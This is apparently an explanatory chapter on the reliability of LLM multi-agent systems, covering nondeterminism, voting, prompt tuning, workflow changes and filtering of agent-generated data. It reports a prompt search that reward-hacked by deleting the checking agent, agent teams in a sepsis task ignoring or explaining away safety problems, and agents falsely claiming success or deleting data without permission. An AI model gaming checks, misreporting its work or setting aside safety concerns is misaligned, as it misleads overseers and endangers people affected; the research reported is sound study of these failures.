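### Sampling, temperature and rounding

A setting called the temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. The software divides the model's score for each token by this number before calculating the probabilities. If there were only two candidates, with scores of 2 and 1, the first would have a 73% chance of being chosen at a temperature of 1 and an 88% chance at 0.5. At a temperature of zero, the software takes the token with the highest score.

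The same request should then produce the same text every time, but on most services it doesn't. The clearest explanation is in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025. Computers round as they add, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,230, it gets 1,234, which it rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 has no effect either. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,230, it gets 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240.

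A model's scores come from a vast number of such additions. A server groups requests from different users into batches, and the size of a batch depends on how busy the server is. The software divides up the additions differently for different batch sizes, to keep the processor fully occupied. The same request can therefore get slightly different scores at different times of day, and if two tokens are almost tied, a different one can come out ahead. Thinking Machines points out that an identical batch gives identical results, which counts against the common explanation that the variation comes from processor cores finishing in an unpredictable order.

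The company asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were the same for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

The company fixed this by rewriting the relevant operations so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. In a separate speed test, a smaller model took 42 seconds to handle 1,000 requests with the fix and 26 without it. Only someone who controls the server can make this change, which excludes most customers of commercial models. Reasoning models often don't let users set the temperature, according to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026).

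Setting the temperature to zero also doesn't reliably make agents more consistent. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of single coding agents on 500 software repair tasks. Overall scores varied between runs at least as much at temperature zero as at the recommended settings. One model, DeepSWE-preview, solved 31.4% of tasks at a temperature of 1 and 20.4% at zero, about a third fewer, and its results still varied between runs at zero.

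### How one word changes a conversation

In one example, two runs at temperature zero began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning about a change to Django, a web framework. One run continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". The first agent searched a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and failed. The second searched a whole directory and succeeded.

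In a group chat, a small difference like this can also change who speaks next. Suppose the planner in the Miami Heat tutorial writes "compare his rebounds in the two seasons" instead of "look up his rebounds in the two seasons". The manager might then choose the data analyst over the search agent. The analyst has no search tool, so it might use up a turn asking for the figures, or invent them.

Many changes of wording do no harm, though. In *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026) studied five agents that discussed health-care financing for 20 rounds. They removed all randomness, checked that reruns were identical, and then altered the model's internal state at a single token. The text changed within the next ten tokens in 604 of the 5,120 trials where the two leading tokens had close scores, and in none of the 2,560 trials where the leading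 token was far ahead.

The researchers followed 15 of the changed conversations to the end. The text remained different in all 15, but the agents' preferences or decisions changed in only four, and the final decision in three. They selected these 15 cases, so the proportions don't show how often a changed word matters in general.

A group of agents with no randomness can still be hard to predict. Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026), in *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, gave such committees paraphrased or reformatted versions of the same scenario, and the committees often reached a different decision even though the facts and options stayed the same. The researchers also tested committees on a commercial model, GPT-4.1-mini, at temperature zero. In one scenario, their fitted growth rates imply that the gap between repeated runs grew about 1.5-fold from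 round 3 to round 20 when the agents had no roles, and about 2.5-fold when they did. Showing the agents fewer past arguments slowed the divergence in all four scenarios tested.

This complicates prompt tuning, because rewording a prompt can change the result even if the new instructions are no better. One run with each prompt therefore proves very little. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with typical variation, detecting an improvement of two percentage points takes about nine runs of the whole 500-task benchmark for each version, and detecting an improvement of one point takes 36.

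### What stayed the same in MAESTRO

In *MAESTRO*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 12 multi-agent systems at least 20 times each. Three of them use AutoGen: Magentic-One, a stock research team and a travel planner.

The researchers compared runs using two measures. The first, Jaccard similarity, is the number of links between agents that appear in both runs, divided by the number that appear in either. The second is the length of the longest series of calls that occurs in the same order in both runs, divided by the length of the longer run. Suppose a planner calls agents in the order search, search, analyst in one run and search, analyst, search in the next. The links are the same, so the Jaccard similarity is 1. Only two of the three calls can be matched in order, so the second measure is 0.67.

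Across the 12 systems, the averages were 0.86 for links and 0.65 for order, so the same agents tended to interact each time, but in a different sequence. The travel planner scored 1.0 on both measures because it uses AutoGen's rotating group chat, in which code sets the order. Neither measure covers what the agents write, so the planner could have recommended a different trip every time.

Ma and colleagues conclude that a system's design affects its stability more than the choice of model does. Their main example is CRAG, a design for answering questions from retrieved documents. Its order similarity across models was 0.97, compared with 0.47 for Plan-and-Execute, a more general design. But elsewhere they list CRAG among the systems with low order similarity, which makes their conclusion less secure.

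MAESTRO used small models, such as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-nano. Rabanser and colleagues found a similar pattern in single agents running on 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents chose similar kinds of actions each time but varied the order, and they often solved a task in one run and failed it in another.

Not all of this variation needs fixing. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) analysed 1,140 runs of single agents with tools. When an agent used nearly the same tools in the same order each time, 90.2% of its runs were correct, compared with 61.2% when it was less consistent. Task difficulty may partly explain this gap, since a hard task could cause both inconsistency and failure. Differences in tool inputs, such as the wording of a search, had no clear effect on success.

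### Failures without an error message

MAESTRO also sorted the failures by type:

| Type of failure | Share of failures |
| --- | --- |
| Missing or underspecified output | 47.6% |
| Wrong fact or entity | 27.7% |
| Empty answer | 16.0% |
| Software exception | 6.4% |
| Timeout | 1.9% |
| Other | 0.5% |

Ma and colleagues classify about 75% of failures as silent, which matches the first two rows. In a silent failure, the system returns something that looks like an answer and the software gives no sign of a problem. Plan-and-Execute answered 48.3% of questions correctly, so it failed on 51.7%. If 75% of those failures were silent, about 39% of its runs would have failed silently.

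The type of failure depended on the model. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite mostly gave answers with too little detail, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite often returned nothing. GPT-4o-mini tended to give complete, confident answers that were wrong. A check for empty answers would therefore catch many of the second model's failures and few of GPT-4o-mini's. (An LLM judge assigned these categories, and other judges sorted some failures differently.)

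### What repetition buys

Suppose a task succeeds in 70% of runs, and the runs are independent. The chance that three runs all fail is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%, so at least one succeeds 97.3% of the time. With a perfect checker, a developer could stop at the first success and would need about 1.4 runs on average.

Without a checker, the developer can't tell which of the three answers are right. Picking one at random gives a right answer 70% of the time, as before. If only two answers are possible, taking the majority answer raises this to 78.4%.

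A weak checker is not much better. Suppose it detects only the quarter of failures that aren't silent, and the developer makes up to three attempts, accepting the first answer that passes. The accepted answer would be correct about 76% of the time, well short of 97.3%.

Real runs are also less independent than this, because some tasks are much harder than others. The results from Bjarnason and colleagues give a rough idea of how much is random. These are their estimates for five runs of each task:

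| | DeepSWE-preview | Devstral 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Solved in every run | 15.5% | 49.1% |
| Solved in some runs | 37.4% | 27.1% |
| Never solved | 47.1% | 23.8% |

DeepSWE-preview succeeded in 34.4% of runs. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% of tasks at least once and failed the other 47.1% every time. If every task had the same 34.4% chance of success, five attempts would solve about 88% of them at least once. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), an agent running on Sonnet passed 24 of 87 tasks at least once in five runs, but only 12 of them every time.

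### Voting, and errors that agree

Voting can work very well when the steps are small and the answers are easy to compare. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), the MAKER system solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. A separate agent handles each move, and its prompt contains only the strategy, the previous move and the current position. For each move, the program requests answers until one is ahead of every other by *k* votes.

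If each answer is right with probability *p*, there is only one wrong alternative, and an answer needs a lead of *k* votes to win, the right answer wins with probability *p*^*k* / (*p*^*k* + (1 − *p*)^*k*). With *p* at 99% and a lead of three votes, the wrong move wins about once in a million steps, and the whole puzzle has a 34% chance of being error-free. A lead of four raises that chance to about 99%. But if *p* is only 40%, a lead of three lowers the chance of choosing correctly to 23%.

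MAKER also discards replies that are too long or in the wrong format. The researchers regard such replies as signs of confusion that can lead several samples to the same mistake. This filtering happens during the run and adds little overhead because the program can immediately request another reply.

The calculated benefit of voting depends on errors being independent. Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), in *The Six Sigma Agent*, calculate that five votes reduce a 5% error rate to 0.11%, assuming that different random seeds and temperatures make errors independent. This assumption can fail badly. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

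Taking a majority vote over repeated runs of one model can make results worse. When GPT-OSS 20B checked altered mathematical solutions in *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026), majority voting lowered one of its scores from 76.3% to 32.0%. Agreement between runs also doesn't reliably show when voting is safe. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026), agreement failed as a way to tell which hard science problems small models should answer by voting.

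### Matching the remedy to the fault

Repeating a task, voting on the answers and discarding bad outputs are useful against random faults. Retrying works well for code with good tests, and voting works well for short answers from a model that is usually right.

Systematic faults need a change to the prompt or the workflow. A strict length filter would probably have rejected almost all of ConvoGen's early conversations, so the 30-token instruction was the better fix. In MAESTRO, Plan-and-Execute repeatedly found the correct answer and then ran out of time because the agent that revises the plan kept rejecting it. Further runs would probably fail the same way unless someone changed that agent's instructions or the rule for accepting an answer.

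Changes to the prompt or workflow can reduce random faults too. Having agents take turns in a fixed order removes variation in who speaks, and a shorter memory slows the spread of small differences. Clearer requests may also help. Yagubyan found that agents were less consistent on vague requests than on precise ones, although the vague and precise requests were for different tasks.

Ten runs are often enough to choose between these remedies. A fault that occurs by chance in half of all runs has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing in all ten, so a fault that appears every time is very probably systematic. Rare faults are harder to find, since one that affects 5% of runs has a 60% chance of not appearing in ten.

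## What changing the prompts achieved in AG2, ChatDev and later systems

Developers often change a prompt without testing the change against an alternative. ConvoGen's 30-token limit clearly shortened the agents' turns, but CAMEL reports no results without its inception prompt, and Anthropic's three ways of organising its game-builders made little difference. The best evidence on prompt tuning comes from experiments that ran the same tasks with the old wording, the new wording and, in some cases, a changed program.

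### AutoGen's tests in 2023

In one of the earliest comparisons, AutoGen's designers, Wu and colleagues, tested two versions of the prompt that a group chat manager uses to choose the next speaker. One version presented the choice as a role-playing game, while the other contained only the roles, the conversation so far and the next speaker's task. They gave 12 tasks to a group of a user proxy, an engineer, a critic and a code executor, and the same tasks to a plain two-agent system.

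| | Role-play prompt | Task-based prompt | Two agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks solved, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9 | 7 | 8 |
| Tasks solved, GPT-4 | 11 | 8 | 9 |
| Model calls per task, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.3 | 4 | 9.9 |
| Model calls per task, GPT-4 | 4.5 | 4 | 6.8 |
| Failures to terminate, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Failures to terminate, GPT-4 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

AutoGen adopted the role-play prompt, which did better with both models, but a lead of two or three tasks out of 12 is weak evidence. Even if the role-play group solved every task that the other group did, a lead of three would be like three coin tosses all landing the same way, which happens a quarter of the time. Wu and colleagues also write that the role-play prompt needed fewer model calls and led to fewer termination failures. Their own figures contradict this for the two group chats, where the role-play prompt needed slightly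 more calls and neither group failed to terminate. Using a group chat seems to have fixed the termination problem, whichever prompt was used.

The chess program provides a clearer contrast. Wu and colleagues removed the board agent, which rejects illegal moves, and instead told both players "You should make sure both you and the opponent are making legal moves." Illegal moves then disrupted the game. This was a demonstration with no counts, but the result is unsurprising. Software can test any move against the rules, whereas the instruction left the players to do so from memory. (The board agent does use a language model to translate chatty remarks into chess notation.)

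Some remedies combine wording and code. In the simulated household tasks of ALFWorld, the assistant often confused finding an object with picking it up. When a third agent supplied reminders such as "You must find and take the object before you can examine it", average success on 134 tasks rose from 54% to 69%. A fixed rule in the code triggers these reminders at the start and whenever the assistant repeats an action three times in a row. Wu and colleagues didn't test the same reminders in the assistant's own system message, so we can't tell how much the timing contributed.

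### AG2 on school mathematics

Cemri and colleagues, the MAST researchers, tested new prompts and a new workflow against the same baseline. For AG2, they used 200 problems from GSM-Plus, a collection of deliberately altered school mathematics problems. In the baseline, one agent solves the problem using Python code, and the other passes on the problem and the results.

The rewritten prompt put the instructions under clear headings and added a verification section that required the assistant to check its solution step by step. It also told the assistant to "take a moment to breathe deeply", and a new clause told it to answer "None" if the problem lacked necessary data.

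The new workflow had three agents. A problem solver reasoned without tools, a coder wrote a program, and a verifier compared their answers. Only the verifier could end the conversation. Cemri and colleagues ran each version six times with each model:

| | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 84.75 ± 1.94% | 84.25 ± 1.86% |
| Rewritten prompt | 89.75 ± 1.44% | 89.00 ± 1.38% |
| New workflow | 85.50 ± 1.18% | 88.83 ± 1.51% |

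The new prompt raised accuracy by about five percentage points, or ten problems out of 200, with both GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The new workflow raised it by about as much with GPT-4o but by less than one point with GPT-4.

To check whether these gains could be due to chance, the researchers used a Wilcoxon test, which measures how consistently one version beats another. With GPT-4o, the *p*-value was 0.03 for both changes, so a difference this consistent would arise about 3% of the time if the change had no effect. For the new workflow with GPT-4, the *p*-value was 0.4, so that gain may well be noise. The researchers call the prompt's gain with GPT-4 significant but give no *p*-value for it.

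If the test was the common paired version, 0.03 is the lowest p-value that six pairs of runs can produce, and it means that the new version did better in all six. That is good evidence that the gain isn't run-to-run variation, but weaker evidence that it would hold on other problems, because all six runs used the same 200 problems.

It is unclear which part of the new prompt helped. Cemri and colleagues emphasise verification, but the clause about missing data may have mattered as much. Under that clause, the assistant could have answered "None" to the unsolvable gift-bow problem, which should have stopped the proxy from telling it to continue. The verifier in the new workflow had a similar instruction, so the test of that workflow covered new wording as well as a new arrangement of agents.

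The researchers also had their LLM judge count MAST failures before and after each change. In both AG2 and ChatDev, the count fell further with the new workflow than with the new prompt. But in AG2, the new workflow solved no more problems than the new prompt did, and with GPT-4 it solved clearly fewer.

### ChatDev on 32 programming tasks

In ChatDev, Cemri and colleagues saw the chief product officer end discussions with the chief executive before the two had dealt with all the requirements. The researchers rewrote the role prompts to give the chief executive "the authority to make final decisions and terminate conversations when appropriate". They also told the tester to check edge cases and not settle for "generic and superficial" ones.

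ChatDev normally goes through its phases once. In the new workflow, the agents return to earlier phases until the chief technology officer confirms that they have dealt with every review comment, or until they reach a maximum number of rounds.

| | Programming tasks | HumanEval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 25.0% | 89.6% |
| Rewritten prompts | 34.4% | 90.3% |
| New workflow | 40.6% | 91.5% |

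The paper is inconsistent about both the tasks and the cause of the gains. Its main text reports the largest gain on ProgramDev, a set of 30 tasks, but a 25% success rate on 30 tasks would mean 7.5 successes. The appendix explains that this experiment used an earlier set of 32 slightly different tasks, and the percentages match 8, 11 and 13 successes out of 32.

The 9.4-point gain came from rewriting the prompts, since the appendix lists it under improved prompts and prints the new wording. The introduction attributes it to a "workflow adjustment" that gave the chief executive the final say, while a later section credits better role descriptions. The 15.6-point gain came from the new workflow. Both gains are measured from the same baseline, so they shouldn't be added together.

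Cemri and colleagues report no repeated runs or significance tests for ChatDev, which solved three more tasks with the new prompts and five more with the new workflow. Even in the best case, where ChatDev still solved all eight tasks it had solved before the changes, a gain of five would be like five coin tosses all landing the same way, which happens one time in 16. For a gain of three, the chance is one in four. The new workflow probably helped, but ChatDev solved only two more tasks with it than with the new prompts, which is too small a difference to establish that the workflow was better.

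The researchers say the improvements aren't substantial and that ChatDev needs more comprehensive changes. The better version failed on 19 of the 32 tasks, which included a two-player chess game and a body mass index calculator.

### How automatic prompt search works

A person rewriting prompts by hand usually tries only a few versions. A program can try hundreds by repeating four steps:

1. A language model proposes new wordings, often after seeing examples of the task or of earlier failures.
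2. The program runs the agents with each wording on a set of practice tasks.
3. It scores the results.
4. It keeps the best wording and uses it as the starting point for the next round.

The practice tasks should be separate from those in the final test, because a search can find wording that works only on the practice tasks.

This is harder with several agents. The right final answer may be known, but usually nobody has written down what the second of five agents should have said, so the program can't score that agent directly. The number of prompt combinations also grows quickly as agents are added. With ten candidate prompts for each of five agents, there are 100,000 combinations.

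Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Design*, reduce the problem by searching in stages. (This is a different group from the one that retrained ChatDev's agents.) Their method, MASS, first improves a single agent's prompt, then tunes small building blocks one at a time, such as a pair of agents that answer and a third that debates with them. MASS searches for both instructions and worked examples to put in the prompt, and it takes the examples from the model's own correct answers.

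In the next stage, MASS combines the blocks. It measures each block's influence by dividing the block's score by the single agent's score, then turns the influences into probabilities with a softmax. Suppose the single agent scores 70%, a debate block 73.5% and a block that criticises and revises answers 68.6%. The influences are 1.05 and 0.98. With a temperature of 0.05, the debate block has about an 80% chance of staying in the pool for a given design, and the other block about 20%. MASS samples many designs, within a limit on the number of agents, and keeps the one that scores best. Finally, it searches for better prompts again, this time with the whole team running.

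Zhou, Wan and colleagues found that, with Gemini 1.5 Pro on competition mathematics, improving one agent's prompt used tokens more efficiently than adding agents with default prompts. Many of the added blocks of agents, such as debate, did not help. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several articles, debate raised the score by 3%, while the other blocks made no difference or lowered it. The final round of prompt search added about 2%. They advise improving each agent's prompt before adding more agents.

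### Prompt search compared with wider changes

MASH, a more recent method presented in *Multi-Agent Harness Optimization Across Node, Edge, and Graph* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026), searches for rules instead of prompts alone. It can change how each agent works, what agents pass to one another and how the group coordinates. The agents' basic roles, the model and the pattern of connections stay fixed.

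After each round, GPT-5.4 reads the traces and works back from a bad decision to the point where necessary information went missing. For example, one agent might report a company's revenue without the year, and another might then compare figures from different years. MASH treats both errors as one failure with one cause, so it doesn't test several versions of the same repair. MASH then proposes up to three new rules. A quick check discards invalid rules, a test on a few tasks discards those that don't help, and a test on a larger, separate set discards those that help only on the tasks that prompted them. MASH adopts at most one change per round, for up to 20 rounds.

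Lin and colleagues compared MASH with other methods on four benchmarks: financial research, document search, crafting-game planning and office work. All the agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model. GEPA, MASPO and MASPOB are mainly methods for improving prompts, and the last two were designed for teams of agents.

| Method | Finance-Agent | BrowseComp-Plus | Plancraft | WorkBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
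| No search | 40.0 | 20.0 | 53.0 | 35.0 |
| GEPA | 39.5 | 20.1 | 51.8 | 34.3 |
| MASPOB | 43.2 | 22.8 | 55.1 | 39.8 |
| MASPO | 45.1 | 23.6 | 56.6 | 41.8 |
| MASH | 52.0 | 29.3 | 60.9 | 48.2 |

The gains from prompt search depended on the method and the task. GEPA, which has a model reflect on earlier runs and rewrite the prompts accordingly, achieved almost nothing here. MASPO, which improves the agents' prompts jointly, gained 3.6 to 6.8 points, and MASH gained 7.9 to 13.2.

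The comparison favours wider changes, although Lin and colleagues both designed MASH and adapted the competing methods to these tests. MASH's rules can affect both wording and code, so its advantage can't be credited to either alone. Compared with another method for improving the software around agents, MASH reduced failures within single agents by 8%, failures between agents by 26% and failures of group coordination by 29%.

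### A search that removed the checker

An automatic search improves whatever its score measures, which may not be what the developer wants. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let the Barbarians In*, tried to improve a small software team based on MetaGPT. Their score was 1/(1 + *n*), where *n* is the number of MAST failures that an LLM judge recorded. Reducing the recorded failures from three to one would therefore raise the score from 0.25 to 0.5.

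They tried three configurations, which differed in what the search could change:

| What the search could change | Programming tasks completed |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing (original team) | 40% |
| Agent definitions and communication | 47% |
| Verification and communication steps | 53% |
| Number and types of agents | 30% |

In the last configuration, the search deleted the agent that checked the work. The score penalised verification failures, so deleting this agent could improve the score by eliminating incorrect checks, even as the software got worse. MAST also has a failure mode for missing checks, so the judge must have either failed to flag the missing verifier or penalised it less than incorrect checking.

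Cheng and colleagues call this reward hacking and recommend limiting what a search can change. Scoring the finished programs would also have helped, because deleting a useful agent would then have lowered the score.

The gains are uncertain too. If the benchmark had 30 tasks, like the ProgramDev set described by the MAST researchers, each improvement was just two tasks. Cheng and colleagues also ran three search programs on the same problem, three times each with two different models. Their average scores ranged from 0.19 to 0.33, below the 0.38 listed for the human-designed system. A search cost no more than $15, but it won't necessarily produce a better system.

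### Giving one agent responsibility for safety

A multi-agent system can also fail because no agent considers a problem its job. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, studied this with teams of nine Claude agents, each with one manager and eight coders. In one task, the team built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

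The team couldn't meet both goals in its instructions. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. In a test set of 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis, the program could treat only 14 within the budget, so it could catch half the cases at most. Reaching 95% would mean catching 27, which would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The safety score is the share of sepsis cases the program caught, so it mostly measures which goal the agents favoured.

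Working alone, an agent usually gave more weight to the patients. With Mythos Preview, teams scored 59 percentage points lower than a single agent, and with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 they scored about 35 points lower. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.1, the gap was five points or less. Srinivasan and colleagues tried several remedies, with about 30 runs for each combination of model and remedy:

| Remedy | Effect on the safety score |
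| --- | --- |
| Group chat for all nine agents | Partial improvement with Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview |
| Another agent must approve each piece of work | Did not close the gap |
| The same, with reviewers told to consider safety | Did not close the gap |
| Every coder told it is responsible for safety | Did not close the gap |
| Coders must report safety concerns to the manager | Did not close the gap |
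| Manager writes a safety document for all the coders | Modest and inconsistent improvement |
| One coder named as safety lead | Worked with three models, uneven with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.1 |
| Safety lead and safety document together | Matched single agents across the models |

The combination also worked in the worst tenth of runs, which matters more for safety than the average does.

The researchers attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program for safety problems. When they found one, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as another agent's responsibility. This would explain why the instruction that made every coder responsible failed.

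This is one of the strongest results in favour of prompt tuning. The safety lead had permission to edit any file, but all the coders already had the tools to do that in a shared workspace, so the change was in the instructions. Giving the same responsibility to one agent worked much better than giving it to eight, which shows how much the details matter.

### When to use a prompt and when to use code

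Instructions are best suited to things that are hard to define exactly. A developer can ask an agent to look for problems outside its own part of the project, but would struggle to write a program that recognises all such problems. Prompts are also easy to change, and the AG2 experiment shows that rewriting one can work as well as adding agents.

Code is better than a prompt when software can check the rule, as it can for a chess move. Some of the instructions in these experiments could have been code. For instance, ChatDev's software could ignore the chief product officer's attempts to end a discussion, which would enforce the chief executive's authority every time. Srinivasan and colleagues' system could have refused any program that caught fewer than 95% of the sepsis cases in a set of practice records, although this would have meant deciding in advance that safety came before cost.

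In IBM's fault-diagnosis tests, GPT-5.1 did far better when code controlled the procedure than when the prompt described it.

But code that controls the workflow can't guarantee that a language model will judge well within it. In the sepsis experiment, a coder couldn't finish a piece of work until a reviewer approved it, but the reviewers still approved work that led to unsafe programs. Likewise, only AG2's verifier could decide when to stop, and with GPT-4 this made little difference to the results.

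Many comparisons also overstate the benefit of a new workflow, because the new workflow often gives the agents more information or more attempts. ChatDev's new workflow, for example, let the agents revise their programs more often. Some of its gain may have come from the extra revisions, and running the old version again might have produced a similar gain.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) compared five ways of organising agents to forecast 100 yes-or-no events, keeping the model, tools and prompt template the same. After correction for multiple comparisons, no two differed significantly in accuracy. A sample of 100 is too small to rule out modest differences, and forecasting without web access is unlike building software. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about workflow gains reported in experiments with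 looser controls.

### Whether the gains carry over

A new prompt may help with one model or task but not another. AG2's rewritten prompt improved results by about five points with both GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but these models are closely related, so this is only limited evidence that the prompt would help with others. The new workflow didn't produce consistent gains across the two models.

ChatDev's new workflow removed a similar share of the baseline's failures on both benchmarks, 21% on the 32 programming tasks and 18% on HumanEval. The new prompts removed 13% and 7%. On HumanEval, the new prompts gained only 0.7 points and the new workflow 1.9, but the baseline already solved 89.6% of the problems, which left little room for improvement. All these figures are rough because they rest on small numbers of extra successes.

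A remedy can also become much less useful when the model improves. In another of AutoGen's 2023 tests, Wu and colleagues had a separate agent check for unsafe code, rather than the agent that wrote it. On 100 tasks, half of them unsafe, this raised a combined measure of precision and recall by 35% with GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 8% with GPT-4.

Better models don't always need less help, though. In the sepsis task, the gap between teams and single agents was largest with Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, but on another task it had the smallest gap. A developer who tested only one task could therefore misjudge whether a team needed a safety lead.

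Lin and colleagues tested transfer more directly. They applied the rules MASH had found for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, unchanged, to GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Both models improved, so the rules weren't just compensating for one model's quirks. Searching again with the new model improved the results further, but starting that search from the transferred rules produced only slightly higher scores than starting from scratch with the same number of rounds.

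## What filtering does to data generated by agents

A filter changes which of the agents' conversations reach the dataset but, unlike a better prompt, doesn't change what the agents write. ConvoGen recommends filtering without testing it, and the researchers who retrained ChatDev's agents on filtered conversations had no unfiltered set for comparison. Several groups that train agents to use tools have since made that comparison, and filtering didn't always help.

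### Five kinds of filter

The simplest filters are a few lines of code, while the strictest carry out the agents' actions and inspect the outcome:

| Filter | Faults it can catch |
| --- | --- |
| Format and length rules | Overlong turns, missing end markers, empty or garbled replies |
| Duplicate removal | Loops, conversations that are nearly the same |
| Safety classifier | Abuse, dangerous advice |
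| LLM judge | Swapped roles, drifting off the task, breaking character |
| Execution check | Unfinished tasks, wrong actions, false claims of success |

Format and length rules take almost no compute to run. *Scaling Generalist Data-Analytic Agents* (2025) discards any run that departs from the required format, has a final answer longer than 1,024 tokens, or mixes languages. *TOUCAN* (2025), a large collection of tool-using runs, also excludes runs with no tool calls, which catches an agent that only promises to do the work.

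The simplest way to remove duplicates is to look for exact repeats. The filter in *Learn-by-interact* (2025) deletes a step if its action and result both match those of the previous step, as when an agent keeps clicking a button that does nothing. This check could miss CAMEL's repeated goodbyes if each were worded differently. Finding those, or nearly identical conversations, requires a measure of similarity.

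A safety classifier is a model that labels text as abusive, dangerous or otherwise unsuitable. It would let loops and swapped roles through because they are usually harmless, and it could miss an unrequested action that the agent describes in innocent terms. *ClawTrack* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) therefore checks the logs of what agents did. A run with a severe violation, such as deleting data without permission, scores zero however well the agent did the rest of the task.

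LLM judges can check for faults that are hard to define in code. In *ToolMind Technical Report* (Yang, Le and colleagues, 2025), one model assesses whether a whole conversation is coherent and meets its goal, then another checks each turn for errors, including "role drift". *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) uses a judge prompted to read the entire conversation and not to rely on whether the task succeeded.

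How developers combine several judges affects how much data they discard. *Learn-by-interact* requires every model on a committee to approve. If three judges each wrongly rejected 10% of good conversations, independently of one another, a unanimous vote would keep only 73% of the good conversations, while a majority vote would keep 97%. But the unanimous vote would let fewer bad conversations through.

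An execution check is the most reliable way to detect when an agent claimed to have issued a refund but didn't, or sent it to the wrong customer. The check works only if someone has defined the right outcome.

### The cost of discarding

If a share *p* of conversations passes the filter, each conversation kept takes 1/*p* attempts on average. That is 1.25 attempts when 80% pass and ten when 10% pass. When independent filters are applied in a row, their pass rates multiply, so three filters that each pass 80% would together pass 51%.

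Running the cheapest filter first saves money. The judge in the MAST study cost about $1.80 per trace, so checking 1,000 traces would cost about $1,800. If a format rule removed 400 of them first, judging the rest would cost about $1,080.

Better instructions also reduce the work needed to produce usable data. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes agents that train other language models. Adding guidance about common failures raised the share of runs kept from 42% to 56% and shortened the average run from 11.9 rounds of work to 9.3. Together, these changes reduced the work behind each kept run from about 28 rounds to 17. ConvoGen's two remedies can therefore complement each other, since a better prompt leaves less for the filter to discard.

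Sometimes a developer can repair a failed run. The program in *Scaling Generalist Data-Analytic Agents* compares several attempts at the same question. If the attempts don't agree, it sends the judge's reasoning to the agent as criticism and has the agent revise its work.

Discarding failed conversations can also change the mix of tasks. Suppose half the tasks are easy and pass 90% of the time, while the other half are hard and pass 30% of the time. Out of 100 conversations, 45 easy ones and 15 hard ones would remain, so the share of hard tasks would fall from a half to a quarter. To restore the even split, the developer would need to attempt hard tasks three times as often as easy ones. Generating more conversations in the original proportions would leave the share at a quarter.

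### How APIGen-MT builds a conversation

*APIGen-MT* (Prabhakar, Liu and colleagues, 2025) generates conversations between a customer and an agent that can use tools. The Salesforce researchers took the tools, company rules and records from τ-bench, a customer service benchmark for a shop and an airline. Of the 28 tools, 15 look up information and 13 change records.

A language model first writes a blueprint for each conversation, which contains the customer's request, the actions that would fulfil it and the information the agent should give the customer. The model works from a sample of tools, rules, records and customer personalities. The program chooses tools that work together, such as one that finds an order and one that cancels it.

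The blueprint then goes through three automatic checks. The first checks its format. The second runs each action in a simulated version of the shop or airline and records what changes. The third applies the company's rules, which the researchers converted into small test programs that can catch an action that is allowed by itself but not after an earlier one.

Next, a committee of language models reviews the blueprint and the recorded changes. Each reviewer gives a score of 0 or 1 on four questions:

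- Do the actions correctly carry out the request?
- Is the request detailed enough, and do the actions cover all of it?
- Do the expected answers give the customer the information requested?
- Is the scenario plausible and reasonably interesting?

The committee decides each score by majority vote, and the blueprint passes if its average score is above a set threshold. If a blueprint fails the automatic checks or the review, the program sends a summary of the problems to the model that wrote it, which tries again. The limit is three rounds of feedback for the shop and five for the airline.

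To create harder tasks, the program joins blueprints that have passed and share the same customer personality. It checks the combination against the company's rules again, because requests that are valid separately can conflict, such as returning an order and cancelling it. A model then writes a single request that covers everything, and the committee reviews the result.

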